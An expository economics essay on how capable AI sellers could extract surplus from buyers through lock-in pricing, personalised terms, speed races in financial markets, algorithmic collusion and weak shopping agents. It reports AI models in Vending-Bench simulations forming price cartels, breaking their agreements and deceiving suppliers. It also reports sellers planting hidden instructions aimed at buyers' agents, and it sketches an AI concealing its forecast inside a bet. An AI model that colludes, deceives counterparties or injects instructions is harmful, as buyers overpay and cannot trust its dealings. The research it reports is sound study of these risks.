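Suppliers raise prices on customers who stay put. The economist Keith Ericson showed this in 2014 for Medicare Part D, the American private drug insurance scheme for older people. Some plans began with a premium just under a cut-off and so received low-income members by default, and years later they still had more members than plans that had just missed the cut-off. Older plans charged about 10% more than comparable new ones. This fits a strategy of attracting people with a cheap plan and then raising its price, like the bookkeeping service with a cheap first year, while opening another cheap plan for newcomers.

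### Software and AI suppliers

Some recent price rises have hit customers who depended on a supplier's software. After Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, it stopped selling permanent licences for VMware's software, which many companies use to run their servers. In a 2024 court case, AT&T complained that Broadcom's new offer amounted to a price increase of 1,050% in one year. That figure describes an offer, and the companies later settled, so it doesn't show what AT&T paid. AT&T also accused Broadcom of breaking an agreement to renew support, and formally fair exchange would forbid such a breach.

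A case involving Microsoft is closer to the example of the AI that doesn't mention a cheaper shop. When Microsoft added the AI assistant Copilot to its Office subscriptions, it raised the price of the personal plan in Australia from A$109 to A$159 a year. In October 2025 the Australian consumer regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had told existing subscribers to accept the increase or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep the old plan at the old price. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Part of the increase paid for a new product, but subscribers who didn't want it could have avoided the whole A$50.

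AI companies depend on suppliers too. Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, offers models from several companies, including OpenAI. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

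OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI also sells a competing programming tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive weapon. Whatever its motives, OpenAI used a clause that gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and it gave about eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract provided for.

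This was a cut-off, but a supplier with the same right could instead offer a new contract at a higher price. Cursor was partly protected because it still had other companies' models, and developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

### Terms fitted to each person

Individual customers differ widely from these averages. One in five monthly gym members paid about $10 per visit or less, while one in ten paid more than $120. A club that could predict attendance could steer people who would rarely come towards the monthly contract and compete for frequent visitors with cheap passes. The newspaper lost wary readers by offering automatic renewal. A seller that could recognise such readers would offer them a trial that ended by itself and keep automatic renewal for everyone else.

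In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, reported that home and motor insurers were identifying customers who were likely to renew and raising their prices. It estimated that six million people would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. Since 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge renewing customers more than they would charge them as new customers.

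An AI could probably predict individual mistakes better than those insurers could, because it could combine hundreds of weak signals. In the gym data, for example, people who paid more per visit also took longer to cancel, but the correlation was only about 0.19, so price per visit explained less than 4% of the variation in how long people took to cancel.

Any estimate of how much the AI would gain is a guess, because the gyms, StubHub and the subscription services didn't fit their terms to each person's mistakes. Adding up the effects would probably overstate the total, since the same person may overlook the fee and forget to cancel, and she can pay for only so many mistakes before she leaves. Customers could also take an offer of automatic renewal as a warning if they knew that the AI made it only to people it expected to forget to cancel.

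A customer who doesn't trust herself to keep track of a subscription can recreate the effect of a replaced card by paying with a virtual card number that she sets to expire after six months. The AI could respond by offering her a large discount if she pays for two years in advance. If she is as optimistic about her future habits as the gym members were, she may well accept.

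## Evidence from financial markets

People in financial markets lose money by trading, unlike the gym members and subscribers, who lost it mostly by doing nothing. They often trade against firms whose computers react thousands of times faster than a person can. Exchanges make sure that every trade goes through and keep detailed records, so researchers can measure how much the slower traders lose to these firms.

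### How to profit from an outdated price

Many of the offers on an exchange come from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices is the spread, which ordinary investors pay to trade immediately.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains how a market maker can lose money even if it is as fast and well informed as everyone else. Suppose the market maker offers to buy a share at 99.99 and sell one at 100.01.

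1. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and every fast firm can see that the share is now worth 100.10.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at 100.01. At the same moment, nine other firms send orders to accept it.
3. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all ten firms are equally fast, one of the nine gets in first 90% of the time.
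4. The winner pays 100.01 for a share worth 100.10. It gains 0.09, and the market maker loses the same amount.

The trade is formally fair, because the winner told no lie and the market maker had publicly offered that price. Both sides have the same information, unlike in adverse selection, but the market maker can't withdraw its offer in time.

Market makers pass these losses on to ordinary investors. If such a jump happens once for every 100 ordinary trades of one share each, the market maker loses an average of 0.081 per 100 trades and has to charge investors about 0.0008 more per trade to break even.

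Budish and colleagues found that competition between fast firms had raised the speed needed to win these opportunities but hadn't made them smaller or rarer. They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price. The nine firms would then have to outbid each other for the outdated offer, which would push the price up to about 100.10 and leave no profit in being first.

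### Counting the races

Ordinary market data can't show how often firms race for outdated offers, because it leaves out the messages that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the British financial regulator had requested. The records contain roughly 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, sent over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

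Aquilina and colleagues counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them was trying to trade, while the others were trying either to trade or to cancel an offer.
- At least one message succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and was never longer than 500.

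| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average share of the 100 largest companies | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Races' share of trading volume in those 100 companies | 22% |
| Average value of a race in those shares | About £2 |
| Cost to trading outside the races | 0.53 basis points |
| Yearly total in the UK | About £60 million |
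| Yearly total in the world's stock markets | About $5 billion |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the races cost an investor who buys £10,000 of shares about 53 pence. Few of the races were coincidences. If messages had arrived at random, the average share among the largest companies would have had fewer than four pairs of messages a day within 500 microseconds of each other.

Six firms won 82% of the races. Other participants had made 58% of the offers, by value, that racing firms accepted. Speed gave market makers only limited protection. The top six tried to cancel their outdated offers about 35% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. When they failed to cancel in time, they lost nearly as much per trade as other participants did.

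The estimates depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, the cost ranges from 0.22 to 1.31 basis points, and the worldwide total from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. The worldwide figures are also extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange in 2015.

### Narrower spreads, and who kept the savings

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%. But automation also made trading cheaper, so investors would not necessarily be better off without fast computers.

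In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began automating updates to the best available prices, which employees of specialist trading firms had made by hand. It did this for a few shares at a time, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, could compare shares that already had automatic updates with shares that didn't. They found that the automatic updates led to more automated trading and, in large companies' shares, narrowed spreads and reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders.

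In their 2007 draft, Hendershott and colleagues also reported that market makers earned more per trade after the change. This surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to make firms pass all the savings on to investors. They suggested that only a few firms had good algorithms at first, so those firms could keep part of the gain.

Suppose automation reduces a market maker's losses to better-informed traders from 3 cents a share to 1 cent, and the market maker then charges investors 1 cent a share less. Investors get half of the 2-cent saving and the market maker keeps the other half.

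According to studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite, trading costs fell mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms have since gone from measuring their speed in milliseconds to microseconds, and sometimes nanoseconds, but the extra speed has probably helped ordinary investors much less than the earlier improvements did.

### What individual investors lose

A cost of 53 pence on £10,000 is too small to matter to most households, but many individual investors lose far more. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, analysed the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan over five years in the late 1990s. Trading reduced individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product.

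| Where the money went | Share of the loss | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction taxes | 34% | 1.3 |
| Commissions | 32% | 1.2 |
| Losses to better traders | 27% | 1.0 |
| Moving in and out of the market at bad times | 7% | 0.3 |

Two thirds of the loss went to the state and to brokers rather than to the people on the other side of the trades. A broker earns a commission whether the customer wins or loses. An AI that charged a fee for each trade could therefore profit by encouraging people to trade more often, even if it never outwitted them.

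Almost all of individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price that someone else has already offered. Investors who posted their own offers and waited lost very little. This fits the bargaining models in which patient bargainers do better, although patient investors may also have differed in other ways.

Taiwan's investors owned shares, which can pay dividends and grow in value, but India's market regulator has studied people who trade derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on the later price of something else, such as a share index. Before costs, one side of a derivative gains exactly what the other loses.

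SEBI (2024), India's securities regulator, reported that 93% of individual derivatives traders lost money over the three years to March 2024. Together they lost more than 1.8 trillion rupees, roughly $22 billion. According to TaxGuru, they spent about 500 billion rupees on transaction costs, a little over a quarter of their losses. Unlike in Taiwan, most of the money they lost therefore went to the traders on the other side.

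In the year to March 2024, foreign investors and firms trading with their own money made 610 billion rupees before costs on the other side of these trades. BW Businessworld reports that large firms using algorithms earned most of it. Some of this profit may have come from trades that the regulator has since alleged were manipulative, and manipulation wouldn't count as formally fair exchange.

| Year to March | Individuals who lost money | Total net loss, in rupees | Average loss per trader, in rupees |
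|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 91% | 748 billion | About 87,000 |
| 2025 | 91% | 1,056 billion | 110,000 |
| 2026 | 87.7% | 917 billion | 117,000 |

The first two rows come from the regulator's July 2025 study, through Tiwari's report in Business Standard and a summary by NISM, a financial training institute. The last row comes from a newer study, described in Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, that covers more brokers. After the regulator tightened its rules, the number of individual traders fell by about a fifth in the year to March 2026, but those who traded lost slightly more on average.

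Similar patterns appear in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, because the events happened less often than the prices implied. As in Taiwan, traders who posted offers did better than those who accepted them.

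Other traders profit when the prices of related contracts are inconsistent. Suppose one contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and costs 55 cents, while another pays $1 if she doesn't win and costs 42 cents. Anyone who buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. Oriol Saguillo and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that traders made about $40 million from mismatches like this in roughly a year on Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi. A fast program can find these mismatches without any information about the candidate.

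### How small losses add up

People who lose very little on each trade can still lose a lot in a year if they trade often. Suppose a woman with £10,000 reinvests the whole amount on each of 250 trading days. At 0.53 basis points per trade, the speed races cost her about £130 a year. If spreads, fees and poor choices cost her another 0.2% per trade, she loses almost £4,000 to them over the year. Someone who makes the same trade once a year loses only about £20.

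A trader who loses a small amount per day, on average, to a more capable AI will find the loss hard to notice because it looks like bad luck. If the value of her account typically moves up or down by 1% a day, it takes about 100 trading days to clearly distinguish an average daily loss of 0.2% from chance. For an average loss of 0.05%, it takes about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years. An AI that traded with her every day could keep its advantage small enough that she would have trouble detecting it from her results.

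Many people also keep trading after they notice they are losing money. In SEBI's 2024 study, more than three quarters of the traders who lost money continued. According to Open, about 90% of those who kept trading after two consecutive years of losses lost money again the next year. They did no better than Indian traders as a whole, so there is little sign that experience helped them.

New traders can also replace those who give up. Business Standard reports that the number of individual derivatives traders in India grew from 5.1 million to 9.6 million in two years. When new customers keep arriving, a seller has less reason to worry about its reputation with those it has already disappointed.

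Some of these people may have accepted poor odds for the excitement or the small chance of a large win, as lottery players do. The loss figures don't show how many did so and how many expected to make money. But only 1% of India's individual traders made more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,200) after costs over the three years, so most people who expected a large win were wrong.

### How far the comparison goes

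The speed races cost so little per trade because a share is the same whoever sells it, everyone can see recent prices, and rival market makers compete to offer better ones. A fast firm can therefore take only the small difference between an outdated offer and the new market price.

None of this limits an AI that sells a machine built for one workshop. If the AI raises its price from 80 to 99, it takes another 19 from the buyer. At the half basis point that Aquilina and colleagues measured, speed races would cost her about 0.004 on a purchase of 80, roughly 4,500 times less. Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the AI could take in a private negotiation.

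Public prices also limit how much traders can profit from knowing more than everyone else. Suppose an AI works out that a share trading at 100 is really worth 120. As it buys, it pushes the price up, and other traders may notice and start buying too, so it makes less profit on each further share. But an AI that negotiates privately can use what it has learned about one buyer without affecting the price it offers the next.

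An ordinary investor can protect herself without being clever or fast. She can buy a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies, keep it for decades, and rely on the prices that competing experts set. A buyer who needs an unusual machine has no such market price, so she would need quotes from other sellers or an independent estimate of its cost.

The large losses of individual traders are also hard to apply to ordinary trade. A speculative bet creates no surplus, so one side can gain only if the other loses. In ordinary trade both sides can gain: a buyer who values the AI's machine at 100 and pays 95 still gains 5. People also choose whether to speculate, and those who do are probably more confident or more willing to take risks than the average shopper. We can't conclude from India's figures that nine out of ten people would lose money by trading with an AI.

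Figures on traders' losses are good evidence that many people will accept losing deals. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade result implies that fully rational people wouldn't bet against someone they knew to be better informed. Millions of people make such bets every year, even though Indian brokers have had to warn customers since 2023 that nine out of ten individual derivatives traders lose money.

An AI could exploit this willingness by adding a bet to an ordinary sale and keeping quiet about its own forecast. Suppose it offers the machine either for 80, or for 70 plus another 20 if electricity prices rise within a year. The buyer thinks there is a 30% chance of a rise, so she expects to pay 76 under the second offer and chooses it. The AI, which forecasts better, puts the chance at 90% and expects her to pay 88. She still gains from the machine, but only 12 on average instead of the 20 she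 would have gained at the fixed price.

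## Competition among AI sellers: models, simulations and market data

An AI that hides a bet in a sale, or asks 99 for a machine that costs it 60, has the most to gain when no other seller is competing for the customer. Suppose a rival AI can supply the same machine at a cost of 65, and both AIs know the machine is worth 100 to the buyer. The rival would go as low as 65, so the first AI has to charge just under 65 to win the sale. It keeps about 5 and the buyer gains about 35.

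The AI's patience and its knowledge of what she would pay no longer affect the price. What matters is how good the second-best seller is:

| Second-best seller's cost | Price | Buyer's gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 61 | 39 | 1 |
| 65 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| 85 | 85 | 15 | 25 |
| No other seller | 100 | 0 | 40 |

A third seller with a cost of 70 would not lower the price, but one with a cost of 62 would save the buyer another 3. If one company had a far more capable AI and all its competitors needed 85 to supply the machine, the AI would still get 25 of the 40 in gains from trade, however many competitors there were.

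### Personalised prices with a rival nearby

A lone seller that knows what each buyer would pay can take the whole surplus. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that the same knowledge can hurt sellers who compete.

Suppose two AIs, Alder and Birch, sell slightly different machines that cost 60 each to supply. Buyers are spread evenly between those who would pay 20 more for Alder's machine and those who would pay 20 more for Birch's. If each AI has to charge everyone the same price, both charge 80.

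If both sellers know each buyer's preference, Birch will offer its machine at 60 to a buyer who prefers Alder's. Alder can then charge her at most 60 plus the value of her preference, which is 65 for a mild preference of 5 and 80 for the strongest. Nobody pays more than before, and the average price falls to 70.

| | Alder's profit per buyer in the market | Birch's profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
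| Both charge a single price | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Only Alder personalises, after Birch has posted its price | 11.25 | 2.50 | 73.75 |
| Both personalise | 5 | 5 | 70 |

Each AI earns more by personalising its prices, whatever the other does, but when both do so, each earns half of what it would if both charged a single price.

Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found in 2024 that this result depends on how many potential buyers actually buy. If nearly everyone buys, personalised prices help consumers and hurt firms. If many people stay out of the market, the effect reverses, because sellers then compete mainly with the buyer's option to go without. They also found that consumers can do worse when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. In the example, buyers with the strongest preference for Alder's machine pay 90 when only Alder personalises, more than in either other case.

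### Competition and money pumps

Competition can also protect people from some of their own mistakes. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a perfectly competitive market nobody makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with. This holds in their model however wrong people are about their own future behaviour. The main restriction is that the value someone places on spending on one day can't depend on what she spends on another.

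Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a woman who has 3 to spend today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. She always gives later days half as much weight as the present one. She wrongly expects that tomorrow she will care equally about the two remaining days, so she would trade today for an even split between them and trade again tomorrow to undo it.

| What she has for the three days | One trader making final offers | Competing traders |
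|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With only one trader, she ends up with less on all three days, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit. When traders compete, they have to exchange money between days at an even rate, so she ends up with what she started with.

Competitive trading can still leave someone worse off. Laibson also considers a person who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Competitive trading again takes her to 3, 2 and 1, and on each of the three days she would have preferred what she started with. No trader makes a profit, so measuring harm only by sellers' profits would miss her loss.

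The theorem also assumes that trading costs nothing. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* concludes that money pumps are plausible in markets with transaction costs, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. The gym members and subscribers in the field studies seem to have made that mistake.

### Buyers who see only one price

Competition does little to lower prices if buyers don't compare sellers. Suppose a hundred AIs can all supply the machine for 60, and getting another quote takes time and trouble that a buyer values at 1. If they all charged 65, any of them could raise its price to 65.90 without losing customers, because saving 0.90 wouldn't justify getting another quote. The others can do the same, and they have a reason to keep raising prices until they reach 100. Peter Diamond published this argument in 1971. It implies that even a tiny search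 cost can lead to the monopoly price, however many sellers there are.

Lowering the cost of each further quote doesn't solve this problem unless it falls to zero. Buyers do better if some of them see several prices at once, as Hal Varian's 1980 model of shop sales illustrates. Suppose there are two AIs, 30% of buyers see only one AI's price, and the rest see both. The AIs then vary their prices unpredictably and together take 30% of the surplus on average. If they could tell which buyers had seen both prices, they would charge those buyers 60 and everyone else 100. They would still take 30% of the surplus, but all of it from buyers who had seen only one price.

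Seeing every price isn't enough if buyers misjudge the products. A buyer tends to choose the product she overrates the most, and its seller can charge her extra for it. Laibson compares how quickly this markup falls as sellers enter the market, setting it at 1 for ten sellers:

| Number of sellers | Buyers' errors have a firm limit and are spread evenly | Buyers' errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
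| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.32 |

If a buyer's errors in judging products follow a bell curve, a few products will always look much better to her than they are, so competition among even a million sellers removes only two thirds of the markup. The markup is proportional to the size of the errors, which gives every seller a reason to keep its product confusing. Hidden fees, such as the price of printer ink, also survive competition because a seller gains no customers by explaining them.

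### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also stop undercutting each other without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two AIs with costs of 60 both charge 100 and split the customers equally, so each earns 20 per period for every buyer in the market. If one AI cut its price to 99.99, it would win all the customers and earn almost 40 per buyer for one period. If the other then cut its price to 60 for good, neither would earn anything afterwards. An AI therefore does better by staying at 100 if its discount factor is above 0.5, meaning it values next period's profit at more than half as much as the same profit now.

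To sustain the price of 100, *n* sellers need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n* between price changes. If each AI's annual discount factor is 0.9 and they change prices once a year, up to ten sellers can sustain that price. If they change prices daily, more than 3,000 can. Faster price changes help competitors punish a price cut before the seller who made it has earned much, although they hurt the lone seller in the Coase conjecture, whose customers waited for it to lower its price.

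This calculation shows only that high prices can last. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would learn to charge them. They used Q-learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge of the market, tries different prices and keeps track of how well each has worked. In their main example, two such programs captured about 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. With four programs, the figure fell to 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

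Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and a smarter competitor could easily exploit them. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also found that the results changed a lot if the programs knew that lowering a price increases sales.

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer.

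We can calculate from their demand formula what is at stake. If a product costs 1 to supply, the two benchmarks are:

| | Competitive outcome | Both sellers under one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Sellers' share of the surplus | 38% | 67% |

The sellers get 38% even when they compete because their products differ, so some buyers prefer one of them.

GPT-4's prices depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. One version included the instruction that GPT-4 "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and another included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly, and its prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose.

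To find the cause, Fish and colleagues stopped the simulation partway, replaced a model's notes with notes from another run about avoiding price wars, and restarted it. The model then charged substantially more. In an update from August 2026, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the two sellers use different algorithms. The doubts about slow learning therefore apply much less to language models, but the simulated markets still lacked most of what could disturb collusion in practice, such as new sellers and large customers who bargain. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents (2024)* reports a related pattern, in which models that chose quantities instead of prices divided the products between them.

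The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which seem to have started using pricing software in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had it, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In their 2020 working paper, margins in places with two stations didn't change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. Margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the software gradually learned not to undercut competitors. Stations without local competitors didn't raise their margins, so better forecasting of demand is an unlikely explanation. In the published version from 2024, margins again rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software.

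A station's margin is a small part of the price of petrol, so drivers paid only slightly more per litre. But competition should be close to ideal between two stations that sell nearly identical fuel and post their prices on large signs.

### Shared software and the RealPage cases

Sellers can avoid price wars without learning to do so if they all take pricing advice from the same source. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data on their rents and that the software used the data to keep rents high. In December 2024 White House economists estimated that pricing software cost tenants in the buildings that used it an average of about $70 extra a month.

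In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage could train the software on that data only once it was at least a year old. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. A month earlier, more than two dozen landlords and managers had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle a separate class action by tenants.

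These cases are about shared secrets and alleged agreements. American law generally lets a seller watch its competitors' public prices and decide not to undercut them. In August 2025 a federal appeals court also rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued didn't argue on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Two AI sellers that behaved like the copies of GPT-4 would probably be even harder to sue, and they would break no rule of formally fair exchange.

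### Cartels between vending machines

The sellers in those pricing experiments couldn't talk to each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, AI models manage competing vending machines at the same location and can exchange messages.

According to Inc. Russia, a July 2026 series of six runs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 selling drinks on a tourist street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price the next day, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management about the breach. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six runs and broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

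When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 undercut the agreed price, customers saved one cent. A seller's willingness to cheat on a price-fixing agreement can protect buyers. Courts won't enforce such an agreement, but sellers can keep to it without them if they trust each other's promises. An AI that never broke its word would be a more dependable cartel member than any of these models.

More capable models don't always collude more. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the later Opus 4.8 as less inclined to do so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. But in September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of these three newer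 models colluded in four games, although all three deceived their suppliers.

The uneven results suggest that a model's training affects whether it colludes at least as much as its capability does. But there were few runs, and the models in the July series knew they were in a simulation, where management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

### An AI that shops for the buyer

An AI agent that collected quotes from every seller would remove the search costs in Diamond's argument. It wouldn't need to be as capable as the sellers. A weaker agent tends to get worse prices when it haggles one-to-one, but choosing the lowest of several final offers for the same machine takes no negotiating skill.

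Current agents don't reliably compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, at the lowest price. When the marketplace gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

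The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. When it returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But these figures measure only which offer the agents took, not how much extra they would have paid for it.

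If a buyer's agent accepts the first offer that leaves her any gain, an AI seller that answers at once can charge 99 even though its rival would have sold the machine for 65. Sellers would then compete on speed instead of price, as in the speed races on stock exchanges. Requiring the agent to set a deadline for quotes and wait until it has passed before choosing would prevent this. Newer models may need this rule less, since the study tested models from 2025 and earlier.

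The rule doesn't help with products that are hard to compare, where the agent has to judge quality and contract terms. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) reported that shopping agents' choices depended on where products appeared on the page, and that sellers could win substantial market share by slightly rewording their descriptions. Some businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* used cruder methods, such as invented awards and hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, while GPT-4o and some smaller models were often swayed by them. Formally fair exchange rules out invented awards but still lets a seller tune true descriptions to one agent's habits.

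### Leaving one superintelligence for another

Rivals might restrain even an AI that doesn't trade fairly. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and is too strong for any government to punish. It can take whatever people produce, but people can move to another superintelligence's territory.

As an example of the model, suppose people in its territory produce 100 a year. If the AI seizes everything, it gets 100 this year, but many people leave and it can take only 20 in each later year. If it skims 60 a year, they stay. Skimming pays if its discount factor is at least

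(100 − 60) / (100 − 20) = 0.5

In bargaining, a patient AI gets more from people, but here its patience protects them from losing everything.

If there is only one superintelligence, people can't leave, but those who expect to lose everything will produce less. By the same calculation, a patient AI will tax people instead of ruining them. In a third case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so people can produce just enough for themselves and offer more only if the AI pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can't punish or escape.

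The model shows why the AI wouldn't take everything, but the figure of 60 is an assumption, and the formula is the same with or without rivals. We need something like the two-seller example to see how much rivals limit what the AI can take. If another superintelligence would take 10 a year and moving to it costs a person the equivalent of 5 a year, the first can't take more than 15 without losing her. A monopolist could take any amount that didn't reduce her future output too much.

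Thompson's model is about taking rather than trading. In its cases with rivals and with a monopolist, the AI never trades, because it gains more by skimming and taxing.

### Conditions that work against each other

Competition returns most of the surplus to buyers if several sellers have similar abilities, buyers can easily compare their offers, and the sellers don't coordinate. The first two conditions make the third harder to meet, because similar sellers with easily compared prices can coordinate more easily. Each can see at once when another cuts its price, and none has a cost advantage that would let it profit from a price war.

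In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Within a year, those prices had risen by 15% to 20%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard, who studied the case, concluded that publication had probably helped the sellers coordinate.

A buyer can compare prices without revealing them to the sellers if she writes down exactly what she needs, asks several AIs for sealed quotes, and keeps the quotes secret. An AI that loses the order then can't be sure whether a competitor undercut it or the buyer preferred another machine, so price cuts are harder to punish. Buyers can also combine many small orders into a few large ones, which gives sellers more reason to undercut each other on each order. If a group of workshops placed one joint order a year, more than ten sellers with an annual discount factor of 0.9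 could no longer sustain a price of 100, though two still could.
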